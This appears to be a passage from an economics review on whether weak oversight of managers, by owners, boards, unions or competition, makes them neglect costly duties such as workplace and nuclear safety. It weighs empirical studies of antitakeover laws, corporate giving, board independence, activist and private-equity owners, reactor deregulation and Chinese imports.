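Evidence from Japan does not depend on American state laws. Many Japanese companies hold shares in one another and rarely sell them to an unfriendly bidder, so their managers have little to fear from the stock market. *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Ikeda, Inoue and Watanabe, 2017) found that managers protected in this way were less likely to make large investments or restructure their businesses. Managers whom institutional investors and independent directors watched closely made such decisions more often. However, these shareholdings were not imposed on companies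 all at once, as a law would be, and they may be most common in old industries with few investments worth making. In that case, the shareholdings would not be the cause of the inactivity.

### What investors thought of the cash

Share prices can show how well investors expect managers to use spare money. When a company receives an extra dollar, its value should rise by about a dollar if investors think its managers will use the money well, and by less if investors expect them to waste it.

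Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, estimated how much investors valued an extra dollar in American companies from 1972 to 2010. In the average company, investors valued it at about 62 cents before a business combination law and about 24 cents more after one. Under either theory about managers, we would expect the value to fall.

Fich and colleagues' explanation is that some companies depend on a few large customers, who hesitate to commit to a supplier that a hostile bidder might break up, and that protection from bidders reassures them. After the laws, investors valued cash more highly at companies with an important industrial customer, but they valued an extra dollar 26 to 30 cents less at companies in concentrated industries with little threat from imports.

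Fich and colleagues call these last companies "quiet life firms", but they chose them by industry and did not observe how their managers behaved. Investors would value the cash less whether they expected managers to neglect it or to spend it on favourite projects. The evidence shows where protecting managers harms shareholders more clearly than it shows how. It also suggests that protection can help a company whose customers or partners need to trust that its promises will still hold after a change of owner.

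### Did the laws protect managers from anything?

All the American evidence so far assumes that the laws made a real difference to managers' security. Legal scholars doubt this because companies already had a stronger defence, the poison pill. A pill gives every shareholder except the hostile bidder the right to new shares, which dilutes the bidder's stake until the takeover becomes too expensive. Delaware's supreme court approved the pill in 1985. A board can adopt one in a day, so Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, says that companies without one have a "shadow pill". A business combination law would therefore add little protection.

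Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, raised a different problem with the timing. Before the laws of the 1980s, 38 states had earlier laws that could force bidders to give weeks of warning and go through official hearings. The Supreme Court in effect struck those down in June 1982. Massachusetts had an early law from May 1976 and passed its business combination law in July 1989. A researcher who treats companies there as unprotected from 1976 to 1989 is therefore wrong about nearly half of those years. About 90 per cent of the companies that Karpoff and Wittry checked had been under an early law before their business combination law took effect.

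They re-tested seven measures from company accounts that earlier researchers had linked to business combination laws. Once they controlled for the early laws, other state laws, important court rulings and companies that had lobbied for protection, four of the seven links were no longer statistically significant. Among companies that had adopted their own defences, none of the seven was significant. For five of the measures, the effect came mainly from the companies that had lobbied, for which the law was not an outside event.

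The plant-level study survives part of this criticism. Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated their main tests using only the years from 1987 on, which excludes the early laws. Factory pay still rose after a law, and closures, openings and productivity still fell. But by 1987 Delaware companies had been free to use poison pills for about two years, so using only the later years leaves the study more open to the objection about pills.

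Karpoff and Wittry wanted economists to keep using the laws in their research. They replied to the legal scholars that using a poison pill has drawbacks for managers and directors, so a law that makes one unnecessary still helps them. Share prices give this argument some support. According to the research that Bertrand and Mullainathan summarise, covered companies lost about half a per cent of their value on average, although some researchers found no effect. One pair of researchers found that takeover attempts rose about 48 per cent less in states that passed laws, but another pair found little sign that the laws reduced takeovers.

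### Baker's re-analysis

Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, re-examined the seven accounting measures and questioned the statistical method. His first objection is that the covered companies may already have been changing before the law. If their profits had been falling for three years beforehand, a simple before-and-after comparison would show lower profits afterwards even if the law did nothing. Looking at each year separately reveals these earlier trends, and Baker found several.

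His second objection is that states acted at different times. Suppose a law reduces a company's productivity by one point every year, and the first state passes such a law in 1985 and the second in 1990. The usual method partly compares the second state's companies with the first state's. After 1990 both groups are losing a point a year, so in that comparison the second law appears to have no effect. With other patterns, the estimate can have the wrong sign.

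Baker corrected this flaw by comparing newly covered companies only with suitable uncovered ones. Most of the earlier findings disappeared, although the flaw tends to hide real effects and correcting it might have strengthened them. Most of the estimates for business combination laws were close to zero. For laws that expressly permitted poison pills, he found some sign of higher debt and overheads, but a further test left little more than a possible small rise in debt, whereas most theories predict that sheltered managers borrow less. He kept his conclusion in a November 2025 version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, whose abstract reports "scant evidence for a consistent and reliable impact".

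Errors in companies' recorded state of incorporation turned out to be a less serious problem than critics had thought. The standard database applies a company's latest state of incorporation to earlier years, so researchers may assign some companies to the wrong law. After Baker corrected these records as far as he could, but before he changed the method, the apparent effects of the laws were if anything clearer. Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had the same problem, checked 200 of their companies by hand and found that only three had moved.

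Baker's results weaken the evidence that the laws reduced company profits, including the findings on competition that build on it. They do not directly contradict the fall in closures, because he did not re-test wages, closures or openings at individual factories. But if the laws barely changed managers' security, they should not have changed how managers ran factories either, and the factory-level results come from a method with the flaws he describes.

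Researchers have also used the same laws in many other studies, which is another reason for caution. Baker cites a count of 81 papers, on subjects from innovation to workplace safety. If the laws affected nothing and each paper reported one test, about four papers would still find a "significant" effect at the usual one-in-twenty threshold. The quiet-life hypothesis remains a plausible reading of the factory data, but its best-known test is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

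### Owners' pressure and good causes

Discretion theory instead predicts that managers who come under more pressure from owners will spend less of the company's money on causes they like. The sums can be large. Intel, for example, has spent about $100 million on education programmes and energy conservation. In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013) looked for two events that increased this pressure.

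The first was a tax cut in 2003, when the United States reduced the top tax rate on dividends from 35 to 15 per cent. Managers who owned shares then kept more of each dollar their company paid out. Suppose a manager gets as much pleasure from giving another dollar of company money to a good cause as from 3.5 cents of her own. If she owns 5 per cent of the shares, a dollar paid in dividends leaves her with 3.25 cents under the old rate and 4.25 cents under the new one, so the tax cut would lead her to stop giving that dollar away.

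The tax cut would not change the behaviour of managers with much smaller or larger holdings. A manager who owns a thousandth of the company would receive less than a tenth of a cent under either tax rate, so she would keep giving. One who owns a fifth would receive 13 cents even under the old rate, so she would not have given the dollar even before the cut. So if giving is an amenity, companies whose managers own a moderate share should cut their giving the most. A general change in attitudes to corporate responsibility would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

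Cheng and colleagues measured good works with ratings from KLD, whose analysts scored companies on the environment, community relations, treatment of employees, diversity and products. They divided companies into thirds by how much their executives owned. In 2003 and 2004, ratings in the middle group fell by 0.22 standard deviations more than in the high-ownership group, a moderate difference. They fell by 0.14 standard deviations more than in the low-ownership group, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. By the end of 2006, the gap with the high-ownership group had widened to 0.29 and the gap with the low-ownership group had narrowed to 0.10.

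The pattern matches discretion theory's prediction, although one side of it is weak. If responsible behaviour had been purely a way of making money, the tax cut would have given managers no reason to do less of it.

The second event was a close vote. Shareholders can propose changes that strengthen their control over managers, such as removing a takeover defence. A company where 51 per cent vote in favour probably resembles one where 49 per cent do, except that the first proposal passes. These votes are not binding, but boards are much more likely to act on a proposal that wins a majority. Cheng and colleagues found that ratings grew more slowly where proposals had narrowly passed than where they had narrowly failed. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation of the yearly change and was significant at the 5 per cent level.

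This comparison works only if chance decides the close votes. A manager who expects to lose narrowly can call her largest shareholders before the meeting, and managers who do this may differ from those who don't. Still, the vote and tax results agree, and a flaw in one test would not explain the result of the other, so together they are better evidence than either would be alone.

### Whose charities get the money?

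A list of donations can sometimes show whether a chief executive cares about the cause, which a rating cannot. *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2015) examined gifts by large American companies, including gifts to charities to which the chief executive had personal ties. It found that companies gave more when their chief executives had stronger charitable interests, and less when their chief executives owned more shares or owners had stronger control. Companies that raised their dividends after the 2003 tax cut also reduced their giving.

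They also found that investors valued a company's cash less when it gave more away. This is easier to explain if managers were spending other people's money on their own causes than if the giving was advertising. A company might still support its chief executive's favourite charity without caring about her tastes, because she knows the charity's staff and can tell whether they will use the money well. That would explain the choice of charity, but not why giving falls when she bears more of the cost.

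This evidence shows managers' tastes more directly than the factory studies do. Managers may close fewer factories out of laziness, kindness or caution, but a wish to avoid work can hardly explain a gift to a museum on whose board the chief executive sits.

### When owners want the good works too

Other tests have gone against discretion theory. *Managerial Discretion and Expense Preference Behavior* (Awh and Primeaux, 1985) compared American electric utilities that had a direct competitor with utilities that had none. If managers like surplus staff and comforts, the monopolies should have spent more on them, but the results did not support that prediction. Alchian and Kessel had expected amenities to be cheapest in regulated monopolies, so the result is awkward for their argument, though it concerns spending inside the company rather than on good causes.

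Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog, in *Socially Responsible Firms* (2016), studied companies in many countries and found that those with less idle cash, managers' pay tied more closely to performance and better protection for small shareholders did more for social causes. These traits are signs that managers are well supervised. High responsibility ratings also tended to go with higher company value. If these activities were mostly a perk for weakly supervised managers, we would expect the opposite.

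The two groups of researchers may disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues write that their results concern the last dollar a company spends on good works and leave open whether most of that spending is profitable. A company might profit from its first $50 million because the money attracts customers, calms regulators and helps with recruitment, and then waste the next $10 million on its chief executive's favorite causes. Well-run companies could spend more in total while wasting less at the margin.

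Wealth also complicates comparisons between companies. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Hong and other economists, who found that companies do more good when they have easy access to money. A profitable company may therefore have high ratings because it can afford to do good, even if the ratings did not raise its profits. Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog used statistical methods meant to deal with such problems, but their evidence does not come from a single event as clear as a tax cut. The tax cut and the close votes are better evidence on the narrower question of what managers do when pressure from owners changes.

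### Two habits in the same manager

In the private-burden model, the same manager, when sheltered from owners, does less of what she dislikes and more of what she enjoys. Bertrand and Mullainathan provide the nearest thing to direct evidence of this. After the antitakeover laws, the same group of companies opened and closed fewer factories and enlarged their office staff. Avoiding the hard decisions looks like the quiet life, and hiring more colleagues looks like Williamson's taste for staff. But these results are averages across many companies, so some managers may have avoided decisions while others hired, and the staff figures are among the study's weaker results.

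The two bodies of evidence also partly measure the same thing. KLD's analysts considered strikes when they scored how a company treated its employees, so a manager who raised wages to avoid a strike could have improved her company's rating without caring about any cause. Some of the fall in ratings after the 2003 tax cut, which gave managers a larger stake in profits, may have come from executives who were no longer avoiding disputes with employees. The donations that Masulis and Reza studied do not have this problem, because giving money to a distant charity does little to prevent such disputes.

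The factory studies cover the 1970s to the 1990s, and the tax cut came in 2003, so the evidence mostly comes from different managers. A better test would follow the same executives through one change in owners' power and record both the conflicts they avoided and the causes they paid for. To cover safety, it would also need records of inspections, repairs and injuries, because a company can earn a good responsibility rating without maintaining its machines.

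## Does weaker oversight by owners and boards make workplaces less safe?

Many American employers must log every work injury that needs more than first aid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, can inspect these logs and fine companies that break its rules. Economists can therefore check whether workers got hurt more often when oversight of managers by owners and boards weakened or strengthened. Injury records are more closely related to safety engineering than factory closures or gifts to charity are.

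### Boards that had to become independent

FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* reports that in November 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules requiring more than half of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning that they had no significant ties to the company or its managers. Many companies already met this standard, so the rules changed only some boards. The New York Stock Exchange exempted controlled companies, where one person or group holds most of the votes, so its rule did not apply to some of the founders most sheltered from oversight.

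Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used the rules to study injuries and summarise their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*. They followed 377 companies from 1996 to 2008, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The rules forced 88 of these companies, which had nearly 1,600 factories, shops and other sites, to change their boards.

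Injury and illness rates at those sites fell by 9 per cent of the sample average, relative to the change at the other companies' sites. If the average were 10 cases a year for every 100 workers, that would mean about 0.9 fewer cases. The probability that a site violated OSHA's standards fell by 17 per cent of its average.

The affected companies started with nearly 4.4 more cases per 100 full-time workers than the others, which could exaggerate the result. If rates everywhere had fallen by a fifth for unrelated reasons, the affected companies would have improved by almost 0.9 cases more than the others, even if their boards had done nothing. But Guo and Wang also found that the affected companies increased their safety spending relative to both assets and sales, and became more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's pay. A general trend would not easily explain these changes.

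### Too little safety or too much?

Guo and Wang assume that some level of safety spending is best for shareholders and that a poorly supervised manager could spend too much or too little. Independent directors' careers depend more on shareholders' approval than other directors' do, so they have a stronger reason to correct either error. If managers had mostly been overspending, the new boards would have cut safety spending and injuries would have risen. Injuries fell, so Guo and Wang conclude that managers had mostly been doing too little.

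In the private-burden model, a stricter board leads to more safety work only if the manager finds that work a burden. The new pay targets fit the idea that managers do, because a chief executive who already enjoyed the work would hardly need a bonus for it. A bonus could also tempt managers to leave injuries out of the log, but violations, which inspectors record, fell too.

The study's weak point is that directors have their own reputations to protect. Safety improved more at companies with more media coverage and a higher risk of lawsuits over their treatment of workers. A director worried about bad publicity might insist on more safety than is profitable, and injuries would then fall even if managers had already been maximizing profits. The gains were also concentrated at companies with more long-term, employee-friendly institutional investors, who may have valued safety for its own sake.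 The study is therefore evidence that managers did less for safety than their directors and main owners wanted, but weaker evidence that doing more would have been profitable.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 accounting conference paper, reaches the opposite result. It uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law from the same wave of reform, and finds that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards. Those companies also became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety targets. One possible reason is that outside directors care too much about current earnings. Lu and Shi (2020), in *The Dark side of Independent Boards, the Case of Corporate Social Responsibility*, similarly found that independent boards raised shareholder value at the expense of employees and consumers.

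Both injury studies could be right if their companies had different kinds of owners. Until someone explains why they disagree, the 9 per cent figure is weak evidence for claims about independent boards in general. Research on friendly boards gives Guo and Wang some support. *Fiduciary duty or loyalty (2021)* linked directors appointed under the sitting chief executive to more corporate misconduct, especially workplace and environmental violations. But a chief executive who is lax about rules may also be more likely to choose friendly directors.

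### Owners who sue and owners who look away

In January 2009, Delaware's supreme court ruled that executives who are not directors owe shareholders the same duties of loyalty and care as directors do. The case was about the failed sale of First Niles Financial and was unrelated to safety, but the ruling exposed these executives to shareholder lawsuits if their neglect cost the company money. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021), in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates at Delaware companies' sites then fell by 8 to 11 per cent compared with similar sites of companies incorporated elsewhere. The fall was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, which is where the ruling made the most difference.

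Some states have passed laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health (2021)*, a doctoral dissertation, found that workplaces became less safe after these laws passed.

Owners can also stop paying attention for reasons unrelated to the company. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, measured how much extreme returns on other investments were likely to distract a company's institutional shareholders. A crash in oil shares, for example, might distract a fund manager who also owns part of a furniture maker. An accident at the furniture factory could not have caused the crash, so the injuries are unlikely to explain the distraction. Zhang found that a one-standard-deviation increase in distraction was associated with about 15 per cent more injuries, relative to the average.

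At the same time, safety spending fell, workloads rose and companies did more to make their reported earnings look better. Heavier workloads do not fit well with the idea that managers wanted a quiet life. Managers seem to be raising the next reported profit while the people who might question how they did it are busy. But they are still avoiding the unpleasant task of defending spending whose benefits nobody can see yet. Safety work can therefore be an effortful duty even for an ambitious manager who pushes everyone else hard.

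### More violations but perhaps fewer accidents

Researchers have also used the antitakeover laws of the 1980s to study safety, although critics doubt that those laws protected managers much more. Companies covered by the laws had significantly more OSHA violations and penalties than similar companies not covered by them. But accidents and employees' complaints tended to fall, though not in every test.

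The fall in accidents may be due to chance. If it is real, one explanation is that neglect takes time to cause injuries. An inspector can spot a missing machine guard during a visit, but years may pass before a worker loses a finger.

Managers' preference for a quiet life could also explain both changes. If managers neglected training and repairs but also stopped pressing for faster output, workers might have had fewer accidents even though their plants were worse maintained. The fall in productivity that Bertrand and Mullainathan found would fit this explanation.

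The fall in complaints is harder to interpret. Workers may complain less because they are safer, because a pay rise has put them in a better mood, or because they fear losing their jobs. Complaints prompt inspections, so we would expect fewer complaints to lead to fewer recorded violations, which makes the rise in violations harder to dismiss. The rise is also the opposite of what we would expect if managers enjoyed safety work and had used their new security to do more of it.

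### When activist investors arrive

Activist investors, usually hedge funds or mutual funds, buy a small part of a company and campaign for changes that will raise its value. *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* found that their campaigns led to more injuries. If managers neglected safety because nobody pressed them, this pressure would be expected to reduce injuries. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Shareholder Activism at What Price?*, one of the study's researchers explains that injury and illness rates rose by 11.74 per cent at the targeted companies' sites, compared with sites of companies that were not targeted. At a site with 100 workers, this is about one extra case a year on top of the usual eight. *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health* also found more injuries after hedge funds targeted a company, together with lower investment in safety and more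 strain on workers.

One possible explanation, from discretion theory, is that managers had been spending more on safety than owners wanted and the activists cut the excess. But safety violations also rose after the campaigns, and a company that only went from generous to adequate safety spending would have little reason to break more rules.

Activists may also care less about savings that arrive later. Suppose a set of machine guards costs $1 million and prevents $400,000 of accident costs a year for four years. An owner who stays all four years gains $600,000, but one who sells after two loses $200,000 unless the buyer can tell what the guards are worth.

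*Hedge Fund Interventions and Target Firms' Labor Practices (2023)* gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Hedge fund campaigns generally led to cuts in staff and related spending, but the cuts were smaller when the funds' stated aims were more short-term. Labour productivity also rose. Activists may simply make companies more efficient in ways that are hard on workers. In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, factories at targeted companies became more productive while employees' hours fell and their wages stagnated, possibly because of better equipment or a faster pace of work.

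The companies may also have been in decline before the activists chose them. *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) compared targets with companies that had resembled them beforehand. It found that investment and employment fell and, contrary to much earlier work, that operating performance did not improve. Prior decline could also distort the injury estimates, because a declining company may cut its safety budget whether or not an activist targets it.

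### Does it matter who the owners are?

Private equity firms also buy companies to make money, but they usually take over the whole company and run it for some years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines 244 listed American companies that such firms bought between 1997 and 2007. After the buyouts, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees compared with similar sites elsewhere, or 11.1 to 15.0 per cent of the earlier level. Inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits, so the fall was probably not just due to under-reporting.

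These owners apparently profited from the improvement. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

The kind of owner therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of pressure. Cohn and colleagues found larger safety improvements at companies that had probably been under the most pressure to report good short-term results. These companies had more analysts following them, more shareholders who traded frequently, and accounts that suggested they had made their profits look somewhat better than they were. Executives told them that after a buyout, managers planned further ahead and collected more information, sometimes about safety. Cohn and colleagues consider the point about short-term pressure speculative. They also found that obvious changes in governance, such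 as a new board chair, did not predict safer workplaces.

A study of profit forecasts by Ozel and Caskey fits the same explanation. According to New Equipment Digest, they found higher injury rates at companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies struggling to reach the forecasts had raised workloads and spent less on training and maintenance.

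Safety also depends on whether a company can afford it. Shen and colleagues cite Cohn and Wardlaw, who found that injury rates rose with debt and fell when companies received unexpected cash. A rich company with inattentive owners could therefore have safer workplaces than a closely watched company that cannot pay for repairs, so a good safety record does not show that managers are trying hard.

### Chief executives who want safe workplaces

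One study suggests that safety engineering itself can be an amenity. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?*, by Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik (2022), found fewer injuries and days off work at companies whose chief executives had more structural power, which comes from their formal position. The authors reason that chief executives benefit privately from low injury rates, so more powerful ones would be freer to pursue that benefit.

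The study compares different companies and doesn't track what happens when a chief executive gains or loses power, so cause and effect could run the other way. Boards may give more authority to chief executives who already run careful companies. According to Safety+Health's *'Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces'*, companies led by their founders also tended to have more injuries. This doesn't fit the theory well, because founders are often protected from oversight and many presumably care about what they have built. Perhaps they care more about the product than about how people make it, or perhaps their companies are younger and growing too fast to be careful.

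### Unions as a check on managers

Workers can put pressure on managers even when owners do not. After the antitakeover laws, violations rose significantly less at unionised companies. Guo and Wang found that independent boards made less difference where unions were strong, presumably because managers there had less room to neglect safety. *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health* found that laws restricting shareholder lawsuits also harmed safety more in industries with few union members. The same pattern follows three different changes in owners' power, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of any one of them.

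In most American jobs, an employer can fire a worker without giving a reason, and some employers fire people who report hazards. A union can defend a worker who reports a broken machine guard and keep raising the problem until someone fixes it. A manager who dislikes conflict then finds it easier to fix the guard than to leave it broken, which may be part of how unions make workplaces safer.

Inspections at American factories rose before union elections and dropped immediately afterwards, almost entirely because of changes in employees' complaints. Safety improved after the elections. A rise in complaints may therefore mean that workers are organising rather than that the factory is becoming more dangerous.

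In *'Right to Work' Makes Workplaces More Dangerous*, the United Steelworkers union cites a study of mines from 1993 to 2010. According to the study, unions reduced traumatic injuries by 14 to 32 per cent and deaths by 29 to 84 per cent. The union has a stake in the subject, and unionised mines may differ from others in ways that affect safety. The figures for deaths are still useful, because mines can hide minor injuries much more easily than deaths.

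Unions would probably do less for AI safety than for workplace safety. A miner who reports a gas leak protects herself and her coworkers, whereas an engineer who reports a badly isolated test may mostly be protecting strangers. She would be risking her career for people outside her union who would never know she spoke up.

### Sprains and explosions

Nearly all these studies measure ordinary injuries, such as sprains, bruises and cuts. During the period that Guo and Wang studied, American private employers had about 4.9 million non-fatal injuries a year and a little over 5,700 fatal ones, or more than 850 non-fatal injuries for every death. A company's injury rate therefore depends mostly on minor accidents and may be a poor guide to its risk of an explosion.

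Managers also get frequent reminders of ordinary injuries. Each injury goes in the log, and a bad record can raise the company's insurance premiums. Inspectors add some pressure, although United Steelworkers counted only 1,767 of them for more than 9.9 million American workplaces in 2019. A manager who neglects the risk of a rare disaster may get no such reminder for years, so the same lack of supervision could lead managers to neglect that risk much more than the risk of ordinary injuries.

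That neglect would also be hard to detect in the records. If weak oversight doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200, researchers who followed 100 poorly supervised companies for ten years would expect five disasters instead of two or three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Violations may be a better warning of rare disasters than injuries are. In 2010 an explosion at a coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Shen and colleagues recount that shareholders then sued directors and executives for disregarding safety rules. But Zhang notes that before the explosion, investors had failed to hold the company's managers accountable for repeated violations. This is only one mine, but inspectors there had found problems while there was still time to fix them. For rare disasters, the rise in violations after the antitakeover laws may therefore matter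 more than the uncertain fall in accidents.

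## Do firms take more care when they face less competition?

Weaker competition, like weaker oversight by owners, puts less pressure on managers, but it can also bring the company rents. In the private-burden model, these effects oppose each other for a manager who dislikes safety engineering, because she has less reason to do the work but can pay for it more easily.

Studies of competition seem to disagree about its effect on safety. Around 2000, many American nuclear reactors began selling their electricity at market prices, and their safety record held steady or improved. In the same period, American factories faced a surge of Chinese imports, and more of their workers got hurt.

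### Reactors that earned the same whether or not they ran

For four decades, regulated utilities owned every American power reactor. Each utility had the sole right to supply its area, and a state commission set its prices to cover operating costs plus a return on investment in equipment. Economists call this cost-plus regulation.

Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, explain why price regulation gave utilities little reason to run reactors well. If a reactor broke down, the utility generated more power at its other plants, which cost more to run, and the regulatory commission then raised prices to cover the difference. The commission rarely refused, because it could not easily tell bad management from bad luck and did not want to seem to be pushing a nuclear plant to take risks.

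In the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical plant with two reactors brings in $120,000 an hour when it runs. Nearly all of this is profit, because nuclear fuel is cheap and the staff are paid whether or not the plant is running.

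Suppose a worn pump has a one-in-ten chance of stopping one of the reactors for ten days. The stoppage would lose $14.4 million in sales, so the expected loss is $1.44 million, and an independent owner would pay $500,000 to replace the pump. A utility under cost-plus regulation would recover the cost of a new pump if it bought one, and the cost of replacement power if the reactor stopped. Its profit would be about the same either way, so the decision would depend on whether the manager minded the trouble of arranging the replacement.

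Alchian and Kessel would have expected this arrangement to produce plenty of amenities for managers, because with profits capped, amenities cost the owners almost nothing. If managers had enjoyed careful maintenance, the utilities would have done a lot of it, and the new owners would have cut it back once it came out of their own profits. If managers had found maintenance a burden, the new owners would have made them do more.

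### What happened after the sales

Davis and Wolfram found that operating efficiency rose by 10 per cent, mainly because reactors stopped less often and for shorter periods. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and found that the effect held.

The new owners might have achieved this by putting off repairs. Hausman (2014) looked for signs of this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at reactors that stayed under price regulation. Her measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure, the safety regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction.

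All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare, but Hausman found similar results when she varied the method. The extra output makes the record more impressive, because a reactor that runs 10 per cent more hours with the same number of malfunctions has about 9 per cent fewer malfunctions per hour.

Hausman's explanation is that the sales made shutdowns expensive. An unsafe event can close a plant for weeks, and an independent owner loses the profit on the electricity it would have sold and also pays for the repair. Better maintenance would therefore increase both output and safety. Consistent with this, Davis and Wolfram found that automatic emergency shutdowns fell. The fall was not statistically significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 5 per cent.

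Fewer shutdowns could also mean that managers had become more reluctant to stop a reactor that needed attention. But managers have little choice about automatic shutdowns, and such reluctance would not explain why there were fewer fires.

The sales also changed who ran the reactors. Most utilities had owned only one or two, but the buyers acquired many, and the three largest companies came to control more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. An owner of many reactors can learn from a fault at one and check the others. Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation explained very little of the rise in output, but it could still have improved safety.

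### A correction to the nuclear results

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008.

Utilities had sold 36 of the 48 reactors by the end of 2002. If market prices had quickly made managers more careful, we would expect some sign of it at those reactors in the next five years. The improvement may have been slow, or too small to detect in such rare events, but a result that depends on two particular years could easily be due to chance.

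Hausman responded to these criticisms in a comment in the same journal. Lei and Tsai's correction concerns initiating events, so it does not directly affect her results on fires, enforcement or radiation. Still, the evidence that safety improved is now weaker than the evidence that output rose. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the new owners did not make the reactors noticeably less safe, even though they ran them harder.

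That claim is enough to count against the idea that the utilities' managers had been treating safety as an amenity. If they had been spending customers' money on more safety than was profitable, we would expect safety to decline somewhat once the spending reduced the owners' profit. But all the reactors had to meet the same federal safety standards, so managers may have had little room to act on their preferences either way.

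### What a safety regulator adds

Hausman argues that nuclear plants need strict safety rules however they sell their power. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. A worn part that does not stop the reactor costs the owner nothing at first, but it becomes expensive if an inspector is likely to find it and order the plant to shut down.

Owners can lose no more than they invested, so they also have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. American law protects nuclear operators further. The economist Anthony Heyes writes that the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for accident damage outside the plant.

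Hausman could not measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophe, because no American reactor in her study had one. She reasonably assumed that plants with more fires and malfunctions are more likely to have a catastrophe. But an owner who fixes whatever might stop production next month could still neglect a flood wall that will probably never be needed.

Some evidence suggests that regulatory scrutiny itself makes nuclear plants safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. Reviewers may have caught faults before the reactors opened. But longer reviews were more common where state governments took part in the licensing, and those states may have kept a closer watch on the plants afterwards.

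### Northeast Utilities prepares for competition

Northeast Utilities, a large New England electricity company, is the best-known case of competition apparently making a nuclear operator less careful. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that its executives tried to make it a low-cost producer to prepare for the competition they expected. The executives held down spending on the nuclear plants while maintenance problems accumulated. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors at the company's Millstone plant in Connecticut were out of service, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not let them restart until it had dealt with the problems. None ran again until 1998.

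The company still sold its power at regulated prices during those years, so it made the cuts in anticipation of competition. This need not contradict Hausman's explanation. A long shutdown was very expensive in the end, but low spending had looked like good management for years before it. An executive who expects to leave before the regulator acts may take that risk, even if it is bad for the owners.

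Earlier experience in other industries was similarly mixed. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2001 report *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, written by outside researchers, examined American airlines and railways and British nuclear power after governments had relaxed economic controls on them. It concluded that deregulation can be compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safe operation is also productive. But it found harmful effects in all three industries, notably from financial pressure, job cuts, greater use of contractors, and trouble combining the safety cultures of merged companies. It also warned that fast, large changes are hard to manage safely.

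### Chinese imports and injured workers

Manufacturing provides more direct evidence on competition, because a foreign rival can take a factory's customers. McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, studied American factories from 1996 to 2007, when imports from China were growing quickly. They found that injury rates rose in the industries that competed with those imports, particularly at small sites. At the smallest, injury risk rose by about 13 per cent, which workers would regard as equivalent to losing 1 to 2 per cent of their wages.

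In a 2014 draft, McManus and Schaur estimated an average increase of about half a case a year for every 100 workers, and an increase of one case at the smallest plants. They found no clear change at the largest plants. These figures may be too low because workers who fear losing their jobs sometimes hide injuries.

Their explanation is that a manager can spend an hour making workers produce more or making the factory safer, and imports make output more urgent. Imports also make future costs matter less. An injury costs a firm money for years, through higher insurance premiums or a less capable replacement, but the firm pays only while it stays in business.

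Suppose an injury costs $10,000 a year at first and this cost fades at 15 per cent a year. With interest at 5 per cent and a yearly risk of closure of 5 per cent, all treated as continuous rates, the expected total is

$10,000 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05) = $40,000.

If imports raise the risk of closure to 30 per cent, the total falls to $20,000. A machine guard that costs $30,000 and prevents one such injury is no longer worth buying. The manager may be working harder than ever and may be right that the guard does not pay. Her neglect comes from too much pressure, so the quiet-life hypothesis does not describe her.

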